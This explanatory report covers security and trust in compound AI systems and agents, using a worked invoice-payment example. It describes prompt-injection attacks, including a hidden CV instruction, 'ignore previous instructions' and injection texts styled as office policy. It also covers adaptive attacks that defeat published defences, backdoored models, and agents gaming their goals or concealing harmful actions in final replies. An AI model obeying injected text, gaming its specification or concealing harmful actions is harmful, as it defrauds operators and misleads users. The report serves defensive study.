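# Trust and Security in Compound AI and Agent Systems

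## How compound AI systems and agents work

A compound AI system is software that does a task with several interacting parts, at least one of them an AI model. The other parts may be search engines, databases, ordinary programs or other models. A customer-service assistant that looks up an order before it answers is a compound system, and so is a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests. Some of these systems also take actions, such as sending messages, changing records and moving money. An agent is a generative model together with software that lets it choose and carry out such actions through tools. A tool is any function outside the model that the software can run on request, such as a search, a database query or a payment.

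Security in these systems concerns whether an attacker, a fault or the system's own behaviour can expose, alter or block things that should be protected. Trust concerns whether people rely on the system and whether it deserves that reliance. Nobody can judge either from the model alone, because the possible damage depends on what the surrounding software connects the model to.

*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), an essay first published on the Berkeley AI Research blog, distinguishes compound systems from models. A language model is a statistical function that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). A compound system "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", which may include repeated calls to models, external tools, and retrievers, which fetch relevant documents. In AlphaCode 2, a Google system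 for programming contests, language models generated up to a million candidate programs for one problem, and other components ran, grouped and filtered them. The added components can change results considerably even when the model stays the same. Google's Gemini scored 83.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when the prompt held five worked examples, and 90.04% when extra code sampled 32 answers and took the most common one if enough of them agreed.

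Two of the reasons Zaharia and colleagues gave for building compound systems bear on security. First, a model trained on a set of documents has no record of who may read each one, so a developer who wants answers drawn only from the files a given user may open has to check access outside the model. Second, training influences a model's behaviour but doesn't guarantee it, whereas code around the model can filter its output. In the same essay, they also warn that combining components, even just a chatbot and a content filter, can create security risks that the model alone does not have. The surrounding code can enforce rules that a model cannot, but each added part is another place where hostile data can get in.

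### Chatbots, pipelines and agents

Consider one office task, dealing with a supplier's invoice, under four designs.

A clerk pastes the invoice into a chatbot and asks whether the total is right. The model produces only text, so the accounts stay the same unless the clerk changes them.

In a fixed pipeline with retrieval, a program takes each incoming invoice, searches the company's files for the matching order, puts both into a prompt and has the model write a summary for the clerk. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A programmer fixed the order of the steps in advance, so it is the same for every invoice. In early 2024, Zaharia and colleagues cited a count by the data company Databricks in which 60% of language-model applications used some form of RAG.

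A single agent gets a goal instead of a sequence of steps set by a programmer. The clerk types "deal with today's invoices", and the model's output determines what the software does next. The software might look up the order, find that the totals differ, search last month's emails for an explanation and then draft a question to the supplier.

A multi-agent system has two or more agents that exchange messages, tasks or results. For example, one agent might read mail while another, with its own instructions and access, makes payments.

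The shift from pipeline to agent matters most for security, and it depends on where the control logic sits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "workflow" for systems in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, and "agent" for those in which models direct their own steps and tool use. It acknowledges that some of its customers use "agent" for both. Many products combine the two by including one open-ended step in a fixed sequence, so checking whether code or model output selects each step is safer than relying on the product's label.

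The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew a similar line when it asked industry for advice on agent security. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". Larger systems may contain several sub-agents and software that orchestrates them. NIST limited its questions to systems that can affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system, and excluded chatbots and RAG systems that do not act autonomously. A fixed pipeline that writes its result into a company's accounts is hard to classify under these tests because it makes a persistent change but has no discretion over its steps.

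The vocabulary is unsettled in other ways too. NIST treats "agentic AI" as another name for agent systems in general, while *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust, risk and security management, reserves the phrase for multi-agent systems built on language models. Recent US federal documents use "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells agencies to do so. The order, which the Hindustan Times reproduced in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same statutory meaning for now. Older documents keep their wording, so NIST's request of January 2026 refers to "AI agents", while the incident guidance it published with two other agencies that October, described by the National Law Review in *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, refers to "SI agents".

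### The agent loop

An agent works by repetition. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent, and Raza and colleagues give much the same account for agents in general. With the invoice task it runs like this:

1. A person or another program sets a goal, for example "check today's supplier emails and have the valid invoices paid".
2. The agent software assembles the context, which is all the text that the model will receive. It holds the goal, standing instructions about the agent's role, a description of each tool with the format for calling it, and whatever earlier steps have produced.
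3. The model generates output from that context. The output is either a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or a request to use a tool.
4. A request for a tool is structured text that names the tool and fills in its inputs, such as `find_invoice(supplier="Harrow Paper", number="4471")`.
5. Ordinary code reads the request, runs the query against the company's records under the company's credentials, and collects the result.
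6. The software appends that result to the context.
7. The software sends the longer context back to the model for the next output, and the cycle continues until the model produces a message with no tool request in it.

In this cycle, the model has no direct access to the company's records. It only produces text, and a separate program holds the password and carries out the model's requests. A developer can therefore put a check between a request and its execution, and the check will apply no matter what text the model produces.

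The result of a tool call is added to the same body of text as the operator's instructions. If the tool fetches an email, the model reads the sender's words along with those instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

Feedback from each step also makes agents useful. If the search finds no invoice 4471, the next output can try another spelling of the supplier's name. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* counts this ability to recover from errors among the main strengths of the design. But relying on feedback also means that nobody can list in advance every action sequence the agent might produce, or test them all.

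Each model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens that one call can use for input and output combined. As OpenAI points out, an agent could fill this window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so the agent software has to manage the space. If it makes room by cutting or condensing older text, it could lose something important, such as an early instruction never to pay a supplier who is missing from the records.

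Memory enters the loop when the software assembles the context. Short-term memory is the recent part of the context. Long-term memory is stored outside it, often in a vector database, which represents passages as numbers so that software can find those most similar to the current task. The software retrieves these passages and adds them to the context. For example, a note that the agent saved in March, "Harrow Paper has moved to a new bank", can affect a payment in June, when the email it came from is no longer in the context.

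Systems with more than one agent use an orchestrator, which splits a goal into subtasks and assigns each to an agent with a suitable role. The orchestrator may be a fixed program or a model running its own loop. Each agent then goes through its own cycle, and its final message is added to the context of whichever agent is waiting for it, much like a tool result. Raza and colleagues also include a shared memory that several agents can read and write, a module that logs the agents' actions, and an interface through which a person can correct or halt them. They combined these components from a review of 180 studies, and a given product may well lack the log or the interface.

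### An assistant that has invoices paid

Suppose a company receives a few dozen supplier invoices a day by email. It sets up an assistant, which is an agent, to read the emails and check each invoice against the ledger, the company's record of suppliers, orders and payments. If the invoice matches an order, the assistant asks a payment agent to pay it. The company's payment provider, a separate firm, runs the payment agent. Finance staff wrote the assistant's standing instructions and look at a summary each evening, but nobody approves individual payments. (NIST notes that companies can deploy agents "with little to no human oversight", so the arrangement is plausible, if unwise.)

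| Part | Data it holds or handles | What it may do | Whose text reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Supplier emails and attached invoices | Receive and store mail | Anyone who has the address |
| Assistant | Emails, ledger records, its own saved notes | Read and answer mail, search the ledger, save notes, send payment requests | Finance staff and, through the mailbox, any sender |
| Long-term memory | Notes on suppliers from earlier days | Store notes and return them | The assistant |
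| Ledger | Suppliers' bank details, orders, past payments | Return records on request | Finance staff |
| Payment agent | Payment requests, access to the company's bank account | Order bank transfers | The assistant and the payment provider |

One morning, an email from Harrow Paper arrives with invoice 4471 for £1,840. The assistant's software fetches the email, and the model's next output requests a ledger search. The search finds an order for the same amount, with no payment recorded against it. The model produces a payment request with a payee, an account number and a sum, and the software sends it to the payment agent. The payment agent runs its own loop, calls the bank's transfer function and returns a confirmation, which the assistant adds to the evening summary.

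Two standards could connect these parts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems, could link the assistant to the mailbox and the ledger. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) could carry the request to the payment agent. It is an open standard that lets agents from different makers find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The company in the example is invented, but the organisations that promote these standards report that both are in use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of MCP's developer kits at over 400 million a month, though this may count the same developers many times. The Foundation, which hosts A2A, reports that the protocol is running in production in supply chains and financial services,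 and that Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it with a layer for authorising payments.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The most obvious one in this system is between the mailbox and the assistant, because the assistant reads a stranger's words every time it opens an email. Another is inside the assistant, where text from the model becomes a command that code runs with the company's credentials. A third is between the company and its payment provider. As a post from the Agentic AI Foundation notes, A2A does not describe what the receiving agent calls inside its own process, so the company sees its request and the confirmation but cannot learn from the protocol what happened in between.

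The boundary in the assistant's memory is easier to miss. When the model saves a claim from an email as a note, the assistant can retrieve it weeks later as its own record. Unless the software also stored the claim's source, nothing shows that it came from a stranger.

### Basic security terms

Security engineers classify harm to information by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people and programs can read the data. If the assistant answers one supplier's question by quoting a rival's prices from the ledger, confidentiality has failed, even though nobody broke into the system. Integrity means that data and actions are correct and that only authorized people and programs can change them. A payment request with the wrong account number lacks integrity, whether a fraudster supplied the number or the model miscopied a digit.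 Availability means that the system works when people need it. Someone could overload the assistant by emailing it thousands of huge attachments, leaving real invoices unpaid. These aims can conflict. A company that freezes all payments after one odd email protects integrity but reduces availability, because its suppliers have to wait for their money.

Least privilege is the rule that each part gets only the access its task needs. The assistant has to search orders and supplier records, but it does not need to read the payroll or edit suppliers' bank details, so its ledger account would permit neither. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the US incident guidance of October 2026 recommends that operators apply the rule to agents in training and testing by limiting their access to sensitive information, systems and tools to what the intended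 tasks require. The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a pipeline, because a pipeline's code shows what access it needs, whereas an agent with the goal "deal with today's invoices" might have a reasonable use for almost any record the business holds.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. Suppose a fraudster writes to the mailbox as Harrow Paper, attaches a copy of a real invoice and gives a new account number. The fraudster has no power over the company's money, but the assistant can request payments. If the assistant's model copies the new number into a request, the assistant has used the company's authority for the fraudster. The payment agent may then also act for the fraudster, because the request is well-formed and comes from the company's assistant.

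Zero trust is a way of designing systems so that no request is treated as safe merely because of where it comes from. In older networks, a program inside the company's network could often reach the ledger or the payment service without further checks. Under zero trust, the payment agent would check for every request that the assistant sent it, that the assistant is allowed to request this type of payment, and that the sum is within its limit. NIST lists zero trust and least privilege among the established practices that organisations have begun to apply to agents. Both would limit what the fraudster could gain, but neither would necessarily stop the Harrow Paper payment, because the assistant sent the request and is allowed to make it, and £1,840 is an unremarkable sum.

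## Why agent security differs from software security

Least privilege and zero trust come from ordinary software security, and an agent is in large part ordinary software. Its code can mishandle a login or a block of memory just as any other program can. In its January 2026 request for advice, NIST set such risks aside as shared with other systems and asked about three that arise because the system contains a machine-learning model:

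- Adversarial data. An attacker tampers with the data that a model learns from, which is data poisoning, or plants text for it to read once it is in use, which is indirect prompt injection.
- Backdoored models. Somebody deliberately builds a hidden response into a model, which then behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a certain phrase on an invoice.
- Harmful behaviour by uncompromised models. Nobody has attacked anything, but the model pursues the wrong objective or games its specification, meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. An assistant told to leave no invoice unpaid by evening might request payment for invoices that match no order.

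The categories overlap a little, since poisoned training data is one way to plant a backdoor. The risks that agents share with other software aren't small, and a company that dealt only with the new ones could still lose money. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) cites a list of over 100 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source agent first released in November 2025.

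The argument that agents need a different approach to security runs roughly as follows:

1. A model reads instructions and data as one sequence, so nothing inside it reliably stops a stranger's text from acting as a command.
2. An agent chooses its steps at run time, so reviewers cannot list them beforehand.
3. Retraining lowers a model's failure rate, whereas a code patch can remove a flaw.
4. An agent may break its operator's policy with no attacker present.

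Therefore, security must limit the consequences of an agent's behaviour and cannot presume that the behaviour will be correct.

If attackers can sometimes steer a model and nobody can fully prevent it, a company has to plan for it to happen. That conclusion doesn't depend on the other two premises. Because an agent's steps are decided at run time, testing gives less assurance than it would for a fixed program. Agents can also fail without an attacker, so even companies that think they have no enemies need to plan for failure.

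### One sequence for instructions and data

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines prompt injection as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, for example by telling a shop's chatbot to disregard its refund rules. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text into something the system will read later, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call. An indirect attacker needs no account on the system, so anyone who knows the address of the invoice assistant's mailbox can reach it.

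Jailbreaking overlaps with prompt injection, but the term usually means getting a model to violate its safety rules, for instance by explaining how to make a weapon. The jailbreaker is typically the user, whereas in indirect injection the user is more likely to be the victim.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack on databases that security engineers have known for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose that a careless programmer lets suppliers look up their invoices by typing a name, and that the program pastes the name into a query:

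`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Harrow Paper'`

Someone who types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a name closes the quotation early. The database then looks for invoices where the supplier is "x" or where "a" equals "a". The second condition is always true, so it returns every supplier's invoices. The database has run part of the attacker's data as an instruction.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database the statement `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?` and sends the user's text separately. The database parses the statement before it fills in the value, so it can only compare the text with supplier names, even if the text contains quotation marks or commands.

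In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against assuming that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database handles instructions and data differently, and a fix can enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. In the article's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve them for interview. The model receives that line and the recruiter's request as tokens in the same prompt.

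Developers have tried to make models distinguish instructions from data. They train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, mark which passages are data, or run detectors over incoming text. David C accepts that such measures can make attacks harder, but describes them as overlaying a distinction on a technology that does not have it. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a confused deputy that no one can fully fix. Writing about current models, he says there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection. This is an engineer's judgement, so the evidence for it has to come from attacks on the defences.

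Perfectly separating instructions from data would solve only part of the problem. The fraudster who writes as Harrow Paper with a new account number could falsely state that the bank details have changed, without giving the assistant any instruction. A parameterised query protects a database because the values inserted into it cannot change the query's meaning. But an assistant is useful because it chooses its next step based on what the email says, so a false statement can redirect it as well as a command can.

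### Attacks on published defences

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, using three automated methods and an online contest with over 500 human participants. In the automated attacks, a program proposes a text, scores how close it came to working, revises it and tries again. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

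The defences against prompt injection worked in quite different ways, and the results were similar:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark which text to trust, or repeat the user's task after the untrusted text | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for a fixed list of attacks |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96%, against 2% for a fixed list |
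| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Another detector of the same general type | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a dummy task and looks for tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The attack texts that worked often looked like office procedure. One was a note about a supposed new company policy requiring staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. Another described the attacker's steps as a security check that the agent had to complete before carrying out the user's request. Neither contains a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" that a filter could look for, and a detector strict enough to stop them would also flag many genuine company notices.

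These percentages don't measure the chance that one malicious email works. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks ample computing power to find out whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing power that would take. In the tests of detectors, the attacking program also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which a fraudster emailing a company would not normally see. They also warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they tested different defences on different tasks. The human contest partly addresses the concern about unrealistic feedback, because its participants had limited information about the systems and still, between them, succeeded in every case in the evaluation. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of those cases.

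Nasr and colleagues still see some use for detectors, since they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks. But the experiment shows that blocking every attack on a test list is weak evidence that a defense will block other attacks. NIST drew the same lesson from its early experiments on agent hijacking, its name for indirect injection that makes an agent take harmful actions, and concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive.

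### Success rates in public contests

Public contests to attack agents give a better idea of how often single attempts succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest against agents built on 22 models. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their deployment policies, and over 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model broke policy repeatedly for every target behaviour. Participants succeeded more often with indirect injection, where they planted text in third-party material, than with direct requests.

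The contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) focused on indirect injection. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some agents called tools, some wrote code and some operated a computer. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and left no clue in its final reply to the user. This test is stricter than checking the action alone, and more realistic, because users tend to see only the final reply. In the invoice example, the agent would have to make a fraudulent payment and list it as routine in the evening summary. Even so, 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3.2%.

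Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of model matters and defences can help. But every model was vulnerable, and some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several model families. An attacker who finds one of these strategies may be able to reuse it against other companies.

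The contest rates for 2025 models don't show how the developers' newer models perform. The rates also average over skilled participants and beginners, and over good and bad ideas, so they are most useful as a rough scale. The most resistant model in the 2026 contest failed about once in 200 tries, and a determined attacker can make that many attempts.

### What a one per cent failure rate means

Suppose each malicious email has a 1% chance of making the assistant request a fraudulent payment, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that a given email fails is 0.99. The chance that 100 emails all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.37. So the chance that at least one succeeds is

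1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

At the contest's 0.5% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, success is practically certain. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers the chance to below 10% for 100 attempts, but it rises back to 63% for an attacker who can make 1,000. If the model becomes ten times harder to fool, the attacker therefore needs ten times as many emails, which takes little extra effort. A clerk who made one mistake in 100 invoices might be acceptable, because people who send honest invoices aren't trying to trigger that mistake.

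The assumption of independence hides several things, and they don't all point the same way.

A model may give nearly the same response to the same text every time. Sending it 100 copies of one email is then close to making a single attempt, and the chance of success stays near 1%. Average failure rates can also mislead. If nine of ten companies are immune to an attack and the tenth fails 10% of the time, the average failure rate is 1%. But 100 attempts against one of these companies, picked at random, have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because they almost always work on the vulnerable company and never on the others.

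However, an attacker whose first email fails can learn from the failure, change the wording and try again, which pushes the figure up. Zou and colleagues measured how the number of queries affected success, using a subset of the contest attacks. Models broke policy for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours with one query, and most reached nearly 100% with ten. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would succeed at least once 89% of the time, so the simple calculation doesn't seem to overstate the risk for these attacks.

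Defenders can also learn from the failures an attacker will probably leave behind while refining a text. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because they may reveal an attack early. A company that noticed three strange payment requests on Monday could disconnect the agent from the mailbox before a hundredth email arrived. It can't do much about attackers who practise elsewhere. If they can rent the same model, they can make the first 99 attempts on their own account and send the company only the text that worked.

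### Steps chosen at run time

Reviewers can read a fixed pipeline's code to see which actions it might take, but an agent chooses its actions as it runs, so they can see only which tools it has. The invoice assistant can read mail, answer it, search the ledger, save a note and send a payment request. Ten calls to these five tools can follow 5¹⁰ different sequences, nearly ten million, without counting differences in what the agent writes in each email or request.

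Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, treat unpredictability as the central difficulty in securing agents. When someone asks an email agent to summarise recent messages, nobody knows beforehand which steps it will take, or everything it could do. This also makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the agent did the task or followed an injected instruction on the way. Pirch and colleagues find the same unpredictability in skills, the add-ons that extend OpenClaw and similar agents. A skill is mostly a description of how to reach a goal, not the fixed procedure people commonly take it for. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context.

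Conventional programs are also hard to characterise completely, as Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge. Testers of a word processor, for example, don't try every sequence of clicks. The premise is better understood as saying that agents are harder to characterise, and that their behaviour varies for a different reason. A programmer wrote the word processor's response to each click, whereas an agent may respond to an unusual email in a way that no person ever considered.

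A stronger reply is that reviewers don't need a complete list. Many companies deploy an agent for a narrow job, and its normal runs look much alike. *Agent-Sentry* presents a defence that relies on this similarity. The system records where the agent obtained each value it passes to a tool, learns patterns from earlier legitimate runs, and stops actions that fall outside them. For example, an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it has used two permitted tools in an order that few legitimate tasks require. On two public benchmarks, the system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

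So it is possible to bound an agent's behaviour without predicting it, but the bounds are imperfect. About one injection in 18 still got through, and if the invoice company saw the same rate of false alarms, it would have to sort out one or two blocked invoices on a typical day. Tighter bounds make an agent less useful. Sequeira and colleagues cite a benchmark of open-ended tasks on which a defence called CaMeL scored zero. CaMeL works out the expected steps from the user's request and enforces them, so a defence of this kind will do little for a company that wants an agent because it can't specify the steps in advance.

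### Patches and retraining

When a programmer replaces an SQL query built by joining strings with a parameterised one, the query becomes safe from injection for every possible input, including ones nobody has thought of. Retraining a model teaches it to produce the desired response to the attacks in the training set, and the developer hopes that this carries over to other attacks. That generalisation can fail badly, as MetaSecAlign's rise from 2% to 96% shows.

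Nasr and colleagues compare the result with earlier research on image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Researchers got meaningful robustness when they kept generating new attacks against the current model during training, but only against the kinds of attack they generated. Retraining is therefore worth doing, but unlike a good patch, it doesn't give developers reason to believe that the flaw is gone.

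This contrast makes ordinary software look somewhat better than it is. A patch removes a flaw only if its author found the cause, and many patches treat only a symptom. OpenClaw has a security audit that searches for a dangerous programming command, but Pirch and colleagues found that it recognised only one way of writing the command and missed all the others. The audit is ordinary code, yet it has the same weakness as a filter for suspicious phrases. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, because few websites had dealt with the risk. Those websites had a fix available, whereas no comparable fix exists yet for models. NIST evidently regards the matter as open, since it asked industry how patching an agent differs from patching traditional software and non-agentic AI.

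### What NIST's proof establishes

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, has also made a mathematical argument that patching won't be enough. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies this result to guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts a system accepts. The article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and in June NIST announced it as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

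The proof begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power, and a policy that blocks some of those prompts. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because putting harmless words in front of a blocked prompt produces a longer blocked prompt. For any large number *n*, only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many blocked prompts can therefore be output only by programs longer than *n* bits.

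Suppose a checker, Vassilev's general term for a guardrail, could verify the statement for at least one blocked prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, and prints that *x*. Writing *n* into the program takes only about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for a large enough *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. It would then print a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program that short can print. This contradiction means the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true.

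Vassilev's reasoning follows a known pattern, taken from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The unverifiable truth in the proof concerns the length of the programs that can print a prompt, which a guardrail doesn't need to know to decide whether to let the prompt through. The prompts in the proof are also, by definition, ones that the policy blocks. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the steps in the 2025 manuscript don't get from that truth to this conclusion. For example, a policy of blocking every prompt would make the system useless, but no adversarial prompt would get past it. The theorem sets no condition on how many harmless prompts a guardrail must accept, and it would need one to rule out robust guardrails.

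Vassilev gives a second version of his argument for real systems, which have a finite context window. He assumes that the system has every program able to output strings up to the window's length. But a finite window allows only a finite set of prompts, which someone could in principle check one by one. Only the size of the set prevents this, and Vassilev observes that Earth does not have enough resources to check every string that fits in a modern window. This practical limit is a good reason to distrust claims of complete testing, and it does not depend on Gödel's results.

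NIST uses the proof to support a move from a "one and done" model of security to continuous monitoring and updating. It recommends that red teams (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf) constantly search for new adversarial prompts, that developers update the guardrails to counter them, and that organisations limit the impact of a successful attack and recover quickly. Vassilev says the aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

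This advice is sensible, but an existence proof could not support it even if every step were correct. The proof doesn't establish how often attacks succeed or how hard they are to find. As Vassilev stresses, it doesn't give attackers a method, and the same is true for defenders. Experiments are needed to tell whether updating helps, and he writes only that a proactive approach "may be effective". Better support comes from defences that passed their developers' tests and then failed against attackers who adapted. These failures show that a guardrail's score goes out of date, and roughly how, which anyone setting a monitoring budget needs to know.

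The proof also does not imply that clever wording can defeat every kind of guardrail. Vassilev counts approval workflows and access controls as guardrails, alongside prompt filters. But ordinary code that refuses any payment above £5,000 compares two numbers, and the wording of an email or invoice has no effect on that comparison.

### Failures with no attacker

NIST's category of harmful behaviour by uncompromised models matters here because a filter for hostile text cannot stop harm that involves no hostile text. Evidence for this category has to come from reports of agents taking actions they were not instructed to take, since contests measure only what attackers can do.

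Some of these failures are mundane. If a user writes "pay the bill" and there are several invoices, the agent might pay the wrong one, with the user's authority, through a permitted tool and in an ordinary sequence of steps. Sequeira and colleagues exclude this case from the scope of their defence. It is still a security failure by the definition of integrity that engineers already use, because the payment was not correct.

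Conventional programs also cause damage without an attacker, through bugs. A payroll program with a rounding error may underpay 500 people, but it will normally underpay them by the same amount when an engineer runs it again, and the engineer can find the line responsible. The model behind an agent can respond differently to the same input, which is why Pirch and colleagues ran each of their test attacks up to three times. A failure that occurs without an attack, appears once in several hundred runs, and has no faulty line behind it is difficult to reproduce and harder to declare fixed.

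### How much of this is new

One could argue that the difference between agent security and software security is overstated, because computers have mixed data and instructions since they began storing both in the same memory. Office documents can contain macros, small programs that criminals have exploited for decades. Any interpreter, a program that runs other programs from their text, will run a malicious program if given one.

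In each of these cases, engineers found a way to stop data from running as code. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute anything in it, a technique called data execution prevention. An administrator can switch macros off, and the document still opens. Pirch and colleagues describe prompt-injection defences as an attempt at data execution prevention for language models, and judge that these defences do not form a robust boundary. An administrator can't switch off a model's response to text as they can macros, because responding to text is all the model does.

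Social engineering is a closer parallel. Criminals have long tricked accounts clerks into paying them by sending false bank details. Like an agent, a clerk receives the boss's instructions and the fraudster's email through the same channel. Companies addressed this by requiring a second signature above a certain sum, or a phone call to the supplier's known number before anyone changed an account, rather than by making clerks impossible to fool. Insider threats are similar, since a bank assumes that some employee will eventually steal and designs its controls accordingly.

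Organisations already limit the consequences of mistakes by fallible people. This seriously weakens the claim that agent security is a new problem, but not the case for limiting the consequences of an agent's mistakes. The remaining difference is scale. Unlike a fraudster trying to fool a clerk, an attacker can rehearse on an exact copy of the agent, and an attack that fools one agent may also fool its copies at a thousand other firms at the same time.

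Pirch and colleagues take the comparison with insiders furthest, treating the language model as an untrusted user of an operating system. The kernel, the core program that controls access to files and devices, enforces the system's rules even if a user is malicious or has fallen for a phishing email. In their analogy, the agent's software corresponds to the kernel, its tools to the requests that programs make to the kernel, and its context to working memory.

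To see how far existing agents follow this model, the study tried 16 attacks on each of four open-source agents, through either messages or a malicious skill. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that was reset before every test, and the machine itself was monitored to see whether the harmful event took place. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three trials.

| Agent | Design | Successful attacks, of 16 | Attacks that did not apply | Successful attacks among the five that sandboxing should stop |
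|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| IronClaw | Built for security | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Nanobot | Very little code | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper | 11 | 0 | 1 |

Sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted view of the system, accounts for much of the difference between the agents' results. OpenClaw doesn't use it by default and fell to all five relevant attacks. The other three agents, which did use it in these tests, let through two of 15 attempts. Sandboxing is an old technology that works regardless of what the model produces. Two attacks succeeded against all four agents: reading another user's secrets and sending messages to people outside the conversation. None of the agents had any protection against either, so those results reflect a lack of controls more than the impossibility of building them.

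Pirch and colleagues conclude that sandboxing and network filtering transfer readily to agents, while other techniques need some adaptation, such as giving each tool a separate context with only the data it needs. Separating data from instructions does not transfer. All four agents they examined put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, and some capabilities remain insecure by design.

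They also report that the choice of model made little difference to a substantial part of the attacks, which overstates what their figures show. When they replaced the original model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, successful attacks on IronClaw fell only from seven to six, but those on OpenClaw fell from 16 to five. They didn't rework the attacks on OpenClaw for the new model, so five is probably too low. Still, a cautious model seems to help most where the surrounding software is weakest. The study covers agents that run on a user's own machine with mostly default settings, and a hosted product with tighter controls might do better.

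A sandbox wouldn't stop the Harrow Paper fraud, because the assistant would commit it with a tool it is allowed to use. David C repeats a rule for such cases from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier may send an invoice and ask about its status, but may not order a payment or change an account number in the ledger. Under the rule, an assistant that has just read Harrow Paper's email could do no more than Harrow Paper could, and the decision to pay would have to rest on something the email cannot alter, such as the account number already in the ledger.

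## Security risks of tool use

Tool-use risk arises when a model's output becomes an action. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe this as text-generation failures turning into "external side effects". In the Harrow Paper fraud, for example, the company loses no money until software turns the assistant's text into a payment request.

Tool use remains risky even when every tool works exactly as its programmer intended, because the model can request harmful actions. Flaws in a tool's own code are a separate problem. For example, an attacker can exploit a SQL injection flaw in a ledger search tool without involving a model, and a programmer can fix it by repairing the faulty line.

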